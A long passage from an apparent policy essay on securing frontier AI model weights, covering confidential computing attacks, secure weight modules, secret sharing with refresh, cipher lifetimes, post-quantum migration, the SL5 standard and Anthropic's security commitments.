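The price of the equipment matters little to a state, which could easily have paid $170,000, but it matters more to a technician with debts or a criminal group. Reaching the machine remains difficult, and De Meulemeester and colleagues name three ways to do it. A technician or contractor may already work beside the servers, someone could tamper with the servers before delivery, or a government could order the owner to let its agents in. A developer that rents computers in many countries cannot rule out such an order. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to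 attack, but this means that the chip's security again depends on guards.

Some attacks do not require physical access to the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract a root secret from Milan, an older generation of AMD's server chips. Two more attacks on AMD chips, Mior and Skyfall, became public in November 2026. Mior worked in all 1,000 attempts on a current chip and could also fake the attestation, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). Both attacks require control of the hypervisor, but confidential computing is meant to keep out attackers who have that control.

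AMD treats these as flaws that it can repair with updates. It dated its own corrections 12 August, but planned to give server makers the full update for Skyfall only in November and the one for Mior in December. Customers then have to wait for their server's maker to release the updates. The details of Mior were therefore public before most owners could protect themselves.

Confidential computing still helps because it leaves fewer insiders in a position to steal the weights. An administrator who controls a server may otherwise be able to read them with ordinary tools, but confidential computing means that person needs an unrepaired flaw or physical access to the machine. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), a research agenda for the field, reports that experts ranked confidential computing fourth among the most important priorities, and describes the gap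 between demonstrations and production systems as substantial. I think it is a good defence against curious or bribed administrators, but a weak one against a state that can send someone to the building.

### A chip that only answers

The same agenda describes a secure weight module, a device that would store the weights, do all the computation inside a tamper-resistant case, and output only answers. This would remove much of what these attacks exploit. Nobody has built one, and the experts ranked it eighth in importance.

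Similar devices have protected cryptographic keys for decades, including the root key of the domain name system. They sign data with the key inside the case and release only the signature. But signing takes little computation, whereas a weight module would have to contain something close to a full AI chip. A frontier model usually runs on many chips, so the connections between modules would need protection too.

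The chip inside would be fixed-function, able to perform only the operations a model needs to produce an answer. Gekker and colleagues describe a memory divided into two parts. One holds the weights, and the chip can write to it only once. The other holds questions, intermediate results and answers. The fixed wiring between them provides no way to copy the weights across. A separate circuit monitors the chip and raises a fault if it attempts an operation that isn't needed to produce an answer. The interface to the outside would only take in questions and send out answers.

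If someone tried to open the case, the module would detect the intrusion and erase its contents. A developer could let it do so at the slightest sign of tampering, since other copies of the weights would remain. Engineers would have to go beyond the main US standard for such devices, FIPS 140-3, because it was not written for state attackers. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against such attackers would take 18 months to 4 years to develop. The complete module is probably several years from production.

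Those estimates come from companies that might be paid to do the work, and they cover only development. Still, part of the technology is already for sale. In November 2026 AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips, designed to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. AMD offers this protection in chips for embedded equipment but says physical attacks are out of scope for its server chips, which suggests that servers lack it partly because few buyers have insisted on it.

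### Why a simpler chip is easier to verify

A general processor is built to run any program, so to prove that it protects the weights, engineers would have to show that no program could get them out. The proof would have to cover billions of transistors and many shortcuts that make the chip faster, and those shortcuts are a common source of flaws.

A weight module would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers, and its chip would allow only a short list of operations. The engineers would need to show that no sequence of those operations sends the weights out, except as part of the calculation behind an answer. Gekker and colleagues say only that such a proof may be more tractable, and their caution is appropriate because the chip does not exist.

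They also point out that today's confidential computing depends on dozens of components, and that a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. If each component has a 0.1% chance per year of developing a usable flaw, the chance that at least one does is about 3% a year with 30 components and 0.3% with three. Having fewer components would help even if the proof of the chip itself never succeeded.

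A proof about the design would not cover everything, as with the seL4 kernel. The factory might build something different from the design, by mistake or because someone had tampered with the plans. A thief might learn about the weights from the chip's power use. The agenda therefore also asks for defences against those attacks.

The module would also leave the weights unprotected until they were loaded into it. Training constantly changes the weights, so it cannot take place in a chip that can write them only once. Of the five environments on RAND's list, training and much research would remain outside the module. A thief would target the weights there instead, so the developer would have to erase or lock away the training copies as soon as it had loaded the modules.

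### What the answers give away

Even a perfect module would not prevent distillation, because a rival can train its own model on the answers alone. Cryptographers spent decades making sure that a signature reveals practically nothing about the key that made it, but people want a model's answers for the knowledge and skill they reveal.

Gekker and colleagues suggest hiding the model's reasoning, returning less detail about the probabilities behind each answer, adding noise and watching for suspicious patterns of questions. Some of these measures would make the model less useful to honest customers. The agenda describes the problem as unsolved and notes that AI has nothing like the body of research that made key-storage devices safe.

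*Toward Secure AI at the Edge* distinguishes an attacker who copies a locked model, one who recovers usable weights from it, and one who only queries the device. A secure weight module would address the first two but not the third, so anyone who stole a customer's API key could use the model until the developer noticed. That is better than losing the weights, because the developer can cut off the account. A distilled copy falls between the two in severity, because the developer can't shut it down but it is usually less capable than the original.

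### Generations of silicon

A developer can install new software overnight, but some flaws in a chip last as long as the machine does. The chip's maker can correct flaws in its updatable code, as with Mior, but not flaws in its circuits, as with Intel's memory encryption, because nobody can rewire a chip that has left the factory.

Suppose a chip without the flaw goes on sale three years after the flaw becomes public, and a developer then replaces a fifth of its machines each year. The developer retires its last vulnerable machine eight years after the flaw becomes public. By year seven it has replaced four-fifths of them, but the weights are still exposed if the remaining fifth hold the same ones. The developer could end the danger soon after the third year by moving its most dangerous models to the new machines first and deleting them from the old ones.

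Replacing chips also gives designers a regular chance to start again with fewer flaws. Suppose each generation lasts five years. Suppose also that the yearly risk from flaws in the first generation starts at 0.2% and rises by 0.2 percentage points a year as people find more flaws, reaching 1% in the fifth year.

| What happens with each new generation | Chance of catastrophic access through chip flaws in 50 years |
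|---|---|
| The same pattern repeats | 26% |
| The risk is half that of the previous generation | 6% |
| The risk halves, but every second redesign brings it back to the original level | 20% |

So far, the record looks most like the last row. Intel's earlier memory protection for personal computers could detect when someone had tampered with encrypted memory or replaced it with old data. When Intel moved the technology to servers, it raised the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte but lost the ability to detect either attack, according to Chuang and colleagues. TEE.fail and DDRop both exploited weaknesses left by that change.

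Newer hardware has also fixed old vulnerabilities. The redesigned DDR5 memory blocks the approach that Battering RAM used, but less than a year later the DDRop attack got in by a different method. AMD added a feature that stops the hypervisor from seeing the encrypted memory, but the Mior attack worked with that feature switched on. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists serious new attacks on confidential computing for each year from 2023 to 2025. Its 2024 list includes HyperTheft, which extracted model weights.

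Researchers published all of these attacks, and a heavily studied field will always seem to have more flaws than one nobody examines, so the list is little evidence of whether the chips are getting worse. But no generation so far has remained unbroken for long. The refill model for software flaws also applies to circuits, because AI companies want faster chips every year or two, and each new design can add flaws while removing others.

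A fixed-function chip might break this pattern, because its makers could leave the security-critical part unchanged from one generation to the next and prove it correct once. But they would have to resist adding features. Model designs also keep changing, so a chip built for today's models may be unable to run those of ten years from now.

A tamper-resistant case also becomes less secure over time, because methods for opening it will improve and the developer cannot upgrade it once it is sealed. A thief who takes a whole module could store it until someone works out how to open it. Developers would therefore have to keep an inventory of every module they had ever loaded with weights, including broken ones awaiting repair, and destroy each one when they retired it.

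## Encryption, split keys and ageing ciphers

A tamper-resistant case has to stay secure for as long as the secret inside it matters, and a lone keyholder has to stay honest for just as long. Threshold sharing removes the dependence on a single holder by splitting a key among n holders so that any k of them can rebuild it, while fewer than k learn nothing about it. A developer could split the key to a model's encrypted backup among five organisations so that any three could open the backup together.

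### How to split a key

The method in *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) uses the fact that two points fix a straight line, while any number of lines pass through a single point. Suppose the secret is 10, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The developer picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 10, such as y = 10 + 3x. Each holder receives the line's height at one of x = 1, 2 and 3, so the three shares are 13, 16 and 19. Any two holders can draw the line and read off the 10, but one holder alone cannot tell where it crosses the axis.

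To require three holders, the developer uses a parabola, because it takes three points to determine one. To require k holders, the developer uses a curve of degree k − 1. Real systems keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime number, so every possible secret is equally likely to a thief with too few shares. Faster computers don't help the thief, because those shares contain no information about the secret.

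*How to Share a Secret* compares Shamir's method of splitting a secret with using padlocks. A cabinet that any six of eleven scientists could open, but no five could, would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. With Shamir's method, each holder keeps one number the same length as the secret, so a share of a 32-byte key takes up 32 bytes.

The scheme also tolerates accidents. If a fire destroys two of five shares and a thief copies two of the other three, the owner can still rebuild the key, but the thief cannot.

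### Refreshing the shares

Splitting a key does not by itself stop risk from accumulating, because a stolen share stays valid and a patient thief can collect others over decades. Suppose each of five holders has a 2% chance per year of losing its share to the thief, independently of the others. After t years, each share has fallen with probability q = 1 − 0.98^t, and the chance that the thief has at least three is

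10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

where 10 is the number of ways to choose three shares out of five. After 20 years q is about 33%, and the thief has the key with a probability of about 21%.

The yearly risk also rises as shares disappear, from 0.008% in the first year to about 2.4% in the twentieth. That last figure is slightly higher than the risk if one holder had kept the whole key.

In 1995 Amir Herzberg and three colleagues described a remedy called proactive refresh, in which the holders regularly renew their shares without changing the key. In the example above, each holder draws a random line through zero and gives each holder the line's height at that holder's position. Each holder then adds these numbers to its share and deletes the old share. If the random lines add up to y = 2x, the shares 13, 16 and 19 become 15, 20 and 25. These lie on the line y = 10 + 5x, so the secret is still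 10, and nobody had to rebuild it. A thief who combined the old 13 with the new 20 would get the line y = 6 + 7x and the wrong secret, 6.

A thief now has to take three shares between one refresh and the next. With yearly refresh, q goes back to 2% every year, so the formula gives a constant yearly risk of 0.0078%.

| Time | Chance of theft, shares never refreshed | Chance of theft, shares refreshed yearly |
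|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.008% | 0.008% |
| 5 years | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 10 years | 4.6% | 0.08% |
| 20 years | 21% | 0.16% |
| 50 years | 74% | 0.39% |

Refreshing the shares monthly instead of yearly cuts the yearly risk about 144-fold, because a thief must steal three shares between one refresh and the next, and has only a twelfth of the time to do it.

These figures assume that each refresh also removes any intruder from the holders' computers. An intruder who is still inside a holder's computer receives the new share, so holders have to rebuild their machines from clean software at each refresh. If intruders typically stayed for five years, the twenty-year risk would rise back to several per cent. Holders also have to destroy their old shares, including backups, because anyone with three shares from the same period can still rebuild the key.

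### Adding holders over time

With a fixed number of holders, refresh keeps the yearly risk constant. The developer has to raise k to make the risk fall. At a 2% yearly chance per share, each step in the next table divides the risk by about 14.

| Shares needed | Yearly risk with yearly refresh |
|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 4 of 7 | 1 in 190,000 |
| 5 of 9 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 6 of 11 | 1 in 37 million |

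A developer that moved down one row every ten years would face a cumulative risk of about 0.08% over the first fifty years, and hardly any more after that. Because the yearly risks add up to a finite total, the developer would have a chance of never suffering a theft.

Raising k without adding holders makes accidental loss of the key more likely. If each holder also has a 2% yearly chance of destroying its share, a scheme that needs all five shares reduces the risk of theft to about 1 in 300 million a year but has a 9.6% yearly chance of locking everyone out. Requiring only four of the five makes the yearly risk about 1 in 1.3 million for theft and 0.4% for loss. A developer that loses a backup may have to pay for a new training run, whereas a theft could lead to deaths, so it makes sense for the developer to accept a higher risk of loss than a bank would.

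### What all the holders have in common

Everything so far depends on the holders failing independently. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance per year of a common-cause failure, one event that exposes enough shares at once. The holders might all run the same software, with the same flaws. Or they might all be in one country, where the government could break into them together or the courts could order them to hand over their shares.

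An event that reaches every holder, even if it is one-twentieth as likely as a single theft, raises the risk over twenty years from 0.16% to about 2.1% and accounts for more than nine-tenths of that total. Moving from 3 of 5 shares to 6 of 11 only lowers the total to 2.0%, because changing the number of shares required can't reduce the risk from an event that exposes them all.

Developers can lower this floor by choosing holders who use different software. The next table applies the 0.1% chance of a flaw to each program the holders use and keeps the 2% risk of separate thefts.

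| Programs used by the five holders | Yearly risk | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| All five use the same one | 0.108% | 2.1% |
| Three use one, two use another | 0.114% | 2.2% |
| Two, two and one | 0.020% | 0.4% |
| Five different programs | 0.009% | 0.18% |

The second row is no improvement, because one flaw can still expose three shares and there are now two programs that could be flawed. Diversity starts to help when no group with a common weakness holds k shares. The same rule applies to countries, so no single government should be able to reach three holders.

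A holder abroad may have weaker security than the developer would like, but this is often worth accepting. If two of the five holders had a 5% yearly risk of theft instead of 2%, the risk from independent thefts would rise to 0.027% a year, about a quarter of the common-cause risk that using holders abroad might remove.

Key holders have to differ in every respect that matters at the same time, which is difficult. Five organisations in five countries may all run the same operating system on the same make of chip. They also protect the same encrypted file, so someone who breaks the cipher can read it without any of their key shares.

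### Computing on weights nobody can read

Split keys protect only weights in storage, such as backups, snapshots and withdrawn models. Once a machine has decrypted the weights to run the model, a thief can attack that machine without needing the keyholders.

Secure multiparty computation is one of two cryptographic methods that would keep the weights hidden even while the model runs. Several servers each hold a share of every weight. To add two split numbers, each server adds its shares of them, and the results are shares of the sum. To multiply them, the servers must exchange messages, and more complicated steps, such as turning scores into probabilities, take many exchanges.

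Fully homomorphic encryption needs only one server. It uses a cipher that lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Each operation adds a little noise, so the computer regularly has to run a computationally intensive clean-up before the noise makes the result impossible to decrypt correctly. The answer is also encrypted, and if the developer used the same key for the weights, anyone holding that key could decrypt both. The developer would therefore want to split the key among several holders who decrypt only answers.

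Both methods are extremely slow. PUMA, a multiparty system from 2023, splits the weights and the question among three servers. It took about five minutes to produce one token from LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with seven billion weights. An ordinary AI chip produces dozens of tokens a second from a model of that size, so PUMA was roughly ten thousand times slower. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take about 42 hours.

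THOR, a 2025 system based on homomorphic encryption, took 10.4 minutes on one AI chip to process a short text with BERT-base, an older model with only 110 million weights. Without encryption, the same chip could do this in thousandths of a second, or around 100,000 times faster. THOR also solves an easier problem than protecting the weights, since it hides the user's text from the server but leaves the weights readable. Most research in this field also aims to protect customers' data, and encrypting the weights as well would take more computation.

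Improvement has been fast, and another hundredfold speedup would not be surprising. Even then, PUMA would run a model a hundred times slower than its unprotected competitors, too slow for a public service. A developer might accept that speed for a few very dangerous models that staff consult rarely. PUMA's guarantee also fails if two of its three servers work together, which brings back the problem of common causes.

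### How long ciphers last

An encrypted file is secure only until someone breaks the encryption, and widely used cryptographic methods have lasted a couple of decades or less. Examples include DES, which was the US government's standard cipher, and the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, which calculate a short fingerprint of a file so that others can check that nobody has altered it.

| Method | Introduced | First practical public break | Years between |
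|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1977 | 1998: a purpose-built machine found a key in 56 hours | 21 |
| MD5 | 1992 | 2004: researchers made two files with the same fingerprint | 12 |
| SHA-1 | 1995 | 2017: researchers did the same | 22 |

The years in the last column are upper limits, since an intelligence agency that breaks a cipher has no reason to announce it. The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could find a DES key in about a day. A large state could have afforded such a machine two decades before the public demonstration.

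People also kept using these methods after they had failed. The US government withdrew DES only in 2005. In 2012, eight years after the first MD5 break, investigators found that the spying program Flame had used a forged Microsoft certificate based on MD5 to disguise itself as a Windows update.

These three are famous because they failed, so their average life is a poor guide to how long ciphers last in general. AES, the usual choice for encrypting large files, has been the US standard since 2001, and nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher. DES fell mainly because its keys were only 56 bits long. A 256-bit AES key has 2^200 times as many possible values, and no foreseeable computer could try them all, so the danger to AES is that someone finds a mathematical shortcut.

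### Reading old recordings

The weakest part of the encryption around weights is probably the way computers agree on an AES key. When a developer sends weights to a new data centre, the two ends usually set up a shared key over the network with public-key cryptography, mostly RSA or elliptic curves. These methods depend on problems that are easy to set and hard to solve, such as finding the two large primes that multiply to a given number. A large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could solve these problems but would not break AES with 256-bit keys.

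Someone who records the whole transfer also records the exchange that set up the key. If they can later solve the mathematical problem that protects the exchange, they can recover the key and decrypt the weights. This tactic is usually called "harvest now, decrypt later" (Pogorelec, 2026, *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*). The NSA believes adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose. A backup is not exposed in this way if staff generated its key on site and never sent the key anywhere.

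Changing the encryption later doesn't protect traffic that has already been recorded. Hurst (2026) points out in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that a company can upgrade both ends of a connection next year, but whoever recorded today's traffic keeps the copy. Suppose the old method has a 1% chance each year of being broken, and a developer replaces it after five years. The chance that a thief can read recordings from those first five years still reaches 18% after twenty years. A break would also expose every recorded transfer on the same day, a common-cause failure across time. Nothing equivalent to refreshing shares can protect the recordings, because the thief controls them.

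The mathematician Michele Mosca adds the time data must stay secret to the time needed to replace its encryption. If weights need to stay secret for fifteen years and the developer needs five years to change its systems, the existing encryption has to last twenty years from today. If the only danger is a rival company, a much shorter time is enough.

### The timetable for new ciphers

Post-quantum cryptography replaces RSA and elliptic curves with methods based on problems that should be hard even for a quantum computer. The US standards agency NIST approved the main replacements in August 2024, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, October 2026) sets out NIST's plan for retiring the old methods.

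NIST will discourage quantum-vulnerable methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). The most sensitive federal systems must change sooner, by the end of 2030 for key agreement and the end of 2031 for signatures. None of these deadlines directly binds AI companies. Britain wants organisations with high-value data to finish their most important changes by 1 January 2031.

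Such deadlines often slip. NIST estimates that full adoption could take 10 to 20 years, as earlier changes of cipher did. EconoTimes also reports that government auditors examined 24 federal agencies in 2026 and found that none had fully carried out the three preparatory steps they checked. Hurst recalls that federal agencies had until December 2009 to sign their internet domains with DNSSEC, and nearly seventeen years later NIST still finds unsigned domains in its scans.

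Signatures are slower to replace than key agreement because so many devices have to be updated to accept the new ones. Anyone who can forge an old signature can pass off malicious software as an official update to any machine that still accepts old signatures, even if it also accepts new ones. Some machines can't be updated. In *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) report an NSA warning that equipment without post-quantum protection may need costly replacement. This could affect confidential computing, because Intel's server chips sign their attestations with a 256-bit elliptic curve.

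While switching to a new encryption method, a developer can combine it with the old one so that a thief has to break both. But one advance in mathematics might weaken both, and AI is now producing such advances quickly.

### What AI has found so far

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two results from Claude Mythos Preview. The model found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a future standard. This took about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The model also sped up an attack on a shortened AES-128 with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. Neither result affected a system in use.

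The HAWK attack was easy to check because, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), anyone could run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and watch it recover keys within hours. A modest speed-up like the AES result is harder to confirm, because nobody can run the attack to the end. A computer-checked proof helps only if human experts have checked that it proves the right statement. In a passage quoted by Willison, Green also argues that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at finding such attacks, since the world is choosing new ciphers anyway and can discard weak ones before relying on them.

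On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that the attack is faster than earlier methods only in theory. Against the versions people use, it is far slower than known attacks, which are themselves too slow to matter. A new review group of 21 cryptographers estimated that the number of quantum operations it needs is at least 302 digits long. Anthropic said the work made it somewhat less confident in these standards over the long run. NIST (2026) remained confident in them, and has chosen a backup for ML-KEM, called HQC, that relies on different mathematics.

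### The joint statement of December 2026

Two days later, US agencies disclosed that AI companies had made other discoveries. The agencies said these affected some cryptography now in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to it, according to Matishak and Martin. On 5 December the two companies gave a little more detail in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI had each been testing unreleased models when their researchers, working independently, discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so a software update that kept the same method would not remove them. The companies said the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, were unrelated to the November papers, and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and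 tightened security around their most capable models. They also brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier.

The companies did not disclose which methods were affected, what resources an attack would require, what techniques they used, or the exact dates of discovery. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the models weakened an assumption or broke a standard completely (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

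Other, indirect evidence suggests that elliptic curves are involved. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed, and that he advised people to assume anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Google announced Chrome would stop accepting certificate authorities' keys based on P-256, a common 256-bit curve, from 15 March 2027, but gave no reason for singling out that curve.

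The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from an NSA list of methods to remove that the smaller curves are probably broken or much weaker than believed. Hurst is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already required larger curves and longer RSA keys, so the NSA might have produced the same list without any new attack. Hurst is right about the list, but his argument doesn't explain Google's decision or how much the AI companies have brought forward their plans.

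An attack costing hundreds of millions of dollars would not immediately threaten most people's messages, but a state might pay that much to read one recorded transfer of a frontier model. If the companies protected past transfers with the affected encryption methods, finishing their own changes in 2027 cannot make recordings of those transfers safe.

The findings also add a reason to steal the models, because one theft could make the next easier. Whoever took one of the unreleased models could use it to look for the same weaknesses and then attack other developers' encryption, even though the companies have withheld their methods.

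For weights in long-term storage, a developer can avoid relying on ciphers by applying Shamir's method to the whole file instead of to its key. Each of five holders would then keep a two-terabyte share that reveals nothing about the weights without two other shares, and no advance in mathematics or computing would change that. Storing the ten terabytes is cheap. Staff would have to carry the shares and their yearly refreshes to the holders on disks, because a thief could record anything sent over a network and decrypt it later. This is too cumbersome for a model that customers are using, but practical for one that may stay in an archive for decades.

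## Security standards, outside checks and law

Most security standards describe a fixed level of protection. Because attackers improve, a company that meets the same standard year after year becomes easier to steal from. The yearly risk can keep falling only if a standard, promise or law also makes companies improve their protection, for example through a test that gets harder over time or a rule that each company copy the one with the best security.

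The next table compares the two kinds of measure, using invented numbers and a starting risk of 2% a year. One measure cuts the risk to 0.5% immediately, but attackers' progress then raises it by 15% a year. The other leaves the risk at 2% at first, then lowers it by 15% a year.

| | Over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large improvement, then none | 3.3% | 9.7% | 41% |
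| Steady tightening from today's level | 7.2% | 10% | 12% |
| Both | 1.8% | 2.6% | 3.2% |

The single improvement is better for someone worried about the next five years. The two are level after about ten years, and by the twentieth year the yearly risk under the fixed standard has risen to 7%.

### The SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to make RAND's highest security level, SL5, achievable by 2028 or 2029. Its technical track has about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier developers and government specialists. The task force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but it doesn't ask them to adopt it now.

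Version 0.1 of the SL5 standard (Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026) contains 43 controls in ten families. It builds on the US government's general catalogue of security controls and covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and trained staff. Thiergart and colleagues expect SL5 to matter most to a developer whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself. By then most of a model's value would come from work inside the company, so the developer could cut the model off from the internet without losing its main use.

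The design starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world. The weights stay within this network in "weight enclaves", groups of machines that run only code staff have tested and signed. Training and all other work that needs the weights happens in these enclaves, where programmers may not work interactively. AI models can still run research experiments in the rest of the network, where the rules are looser.

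Hardware restricts how much data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers must go out on encrypted disks. Each enclave must also fit within one facility. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, and they ask for ideas. They let each developer set the data limit and give no schedule for lowering it as compression improves.

The buildings follow the rules for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle secret material. They have no windows unless safety codes require them, no wireless devices, and entrances with two interlocking doors so that nobody can follow someone else in. Racks that hold the weights need shielding that cuts radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, because an attacker might otherwise learn something from the chips' signals.

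Every job gets one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 to SenL-5.

| Level | Who or what it covers | Some of the added duties and checks |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Ordinary company access | Background disclosure form, new screening every 18 months |
| SenL-3 | Greater access | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Greater access still | Interviews with the employee and referees, notice of travel |
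| SenL-5 | Custodians of the weights | New screening every 13 months, restrictions after leaving |

Only people at SenL-5 may enter the protected areas unescorted, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. A custodian must also take part in approving any operation on the weights. The repeated screening is sensible because Herbig found that many people start spying in middle age.

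A company can't search the records that a government uses for security clearances, though, which limits its screening. Thiergart and colleagues think developers may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legislation to vet staff well enough. Governments also control access to the strongest NSA-certified encryption devices and to a programme of trusted chip factories. The draft also lets a company's own chief security officer certify its buildings, but lists as an open question whether this gives real assurance.

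The timetable is a problem too. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, at least a year before the task force's target. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, by default, SL5 will probably arrive after automated AI research does. Thiergart's team is now building mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers, according to MATS, a research training programme.

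By the test at the start of this section, the draft mostly sets a fixed level of protection. Its recurring duties, including the screening and yearly reviews of which jobs are sensitive, maintain that level but don't raise it. The requirement that comes closest to raising it is to invest in detecting data that attackers have designed to corrupt an AI system, which is an unsolved problem. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national programme to reach the same level. Such a programme could produce the large drop in the first row of the table, but someone would still have to keep improving the defences afterwards.

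### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic has published more about its security plans than any other leading developer. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the company says the whole industry should have security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological or chemical weapon, and for models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

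Anthropic does not commit to that level, only to maintaining or improving its present protections, called ASL-3. It argues that if careful developers stopped to build stronger defences while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that earlier versions of the policy presented SL4 as something Anthropic itself would reach. Those versions also let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without them. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. The blogger thezvi was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, finding almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models.

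One part of Anthropic's policy could tighten protection over time. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, and could introduce that safeguard at similar or lower cost, the company will make "a significant effort" to match it. If every developer adopted this rule, one company's improvements would spread to the others.

The matching rule will probably work worse for security than for other kinds of safety. Companies hide the details of how they protect their weights to avoid helping thieves, but this also makes it hard for competitors to get strong evidence of a better method. For the rule to work for security, someone must therefore be able to inspect several companies' protections and tell each company where it lags.

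A stronger promise applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model that can automate AI research and it is clear that no competitor is close. Anthropic would then delay development until it could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained. It would also delay to match its competitors if all those at the frontier had made such an argument. The promise to delay while ahead ends when Anthropic loses its lead, so it might apply for only a few months.

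Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. The review doesn't cover whether those procedures made anyone safer. A site can have good ratings on paper and still have weak security, as Y-12 did.

### The roadmap from May to October

Anthropic sets out its plans for stronger security in a separate roadmap, a public list of dated goals. The company grades its own progress and can change the goals. It also warns that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers", because attackers keep adapting.

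In May 2026 Anthropic postponed its most ambitious security research from 15 May to 30 September so that the same people could work on ordinary improvements. It also said that, after its first discussions, it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible in the next one to two years.

By 19 October Anthropic had nevertheless built a prototype setup for doing its main research under extreme security, and had run real workloads in it to measure how much productivity would be lost. It had also studied which systems would take longest to prepare for disconnection from outside networks. The prototype did not have equally strong physical security. The company planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future" but gave no date.

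Anthropic had also built a prototype, based on an idea from Rinberg and colleagues, that checks whether answers came from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began cryptographically signing all model output sent between its internal systems, so that the receiving system can tell if anyone has altered it. The signatures have already exposed one rare, harmless fault.

This progress in five months makes the doubts raised in May look somewhat too pessimistic, but a prototype doesn't protect the weights that customers and staff use every day. The main goal for ordinary security is to complete "a strong majority" of an unpublished list of improvements by 1 July 2027. In October Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to its plans, as it builds more of its own.

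The roadmap comes closer than the SL5 standard to tightening automatically, because Anthropic replaces completed goals with new ones. But no one outside the company can insist that each new goal be harder than the last. In May, Anthropic decided not to renew a goal on data retention, and in October it retired an alignment goal without replacing it.

### A dispute about insiders

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, which accused Anthropic of probably breaking its own policy. The policy then in force promised strong protection against several groups, including corporate espionage teams. But copies of Claude's weights were in many data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of those companies approved a theft, its staff could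 reach the machines, alter the access records and extract the weights without much difficulty.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections to all its deployments, including those in the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He later pointed to a change of 14 May 2025 that removed "sophisticated insiders" from the list of attackers the standard must stop. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, agreed that Habryka's scenario was outside the policy. He doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners or that executives would approve such a theft.

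The argument then moved to the meaning of "insider". Habryka and most of the people he had asked took it to mean Anthropic's own staff, perhaps 50 to 100 of whom had the relevant access. He thought Karnofsky's reading would also include executives and technicians at the cloud companies, for a total of 2,000 to 3,000 people. Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. He said he would push for clearer wording in the next version.

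Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that one of the three cloud companies would think such a theft worth attempting within a year. He did not consider Anthropic's decision especially reckless. His main complaint was that the company promised more than it was doing.

Outsiders cannot settle the factual question, because Anthropic will not discuss its arrangements with particular partners. Cheap physical attacks on servers, such as DDRop, have since strengthened Habryka's technical point. The motive he suggests for the theft is less convincing, because a cloud company caught stealing from a customer would lose far more than a model is worth.

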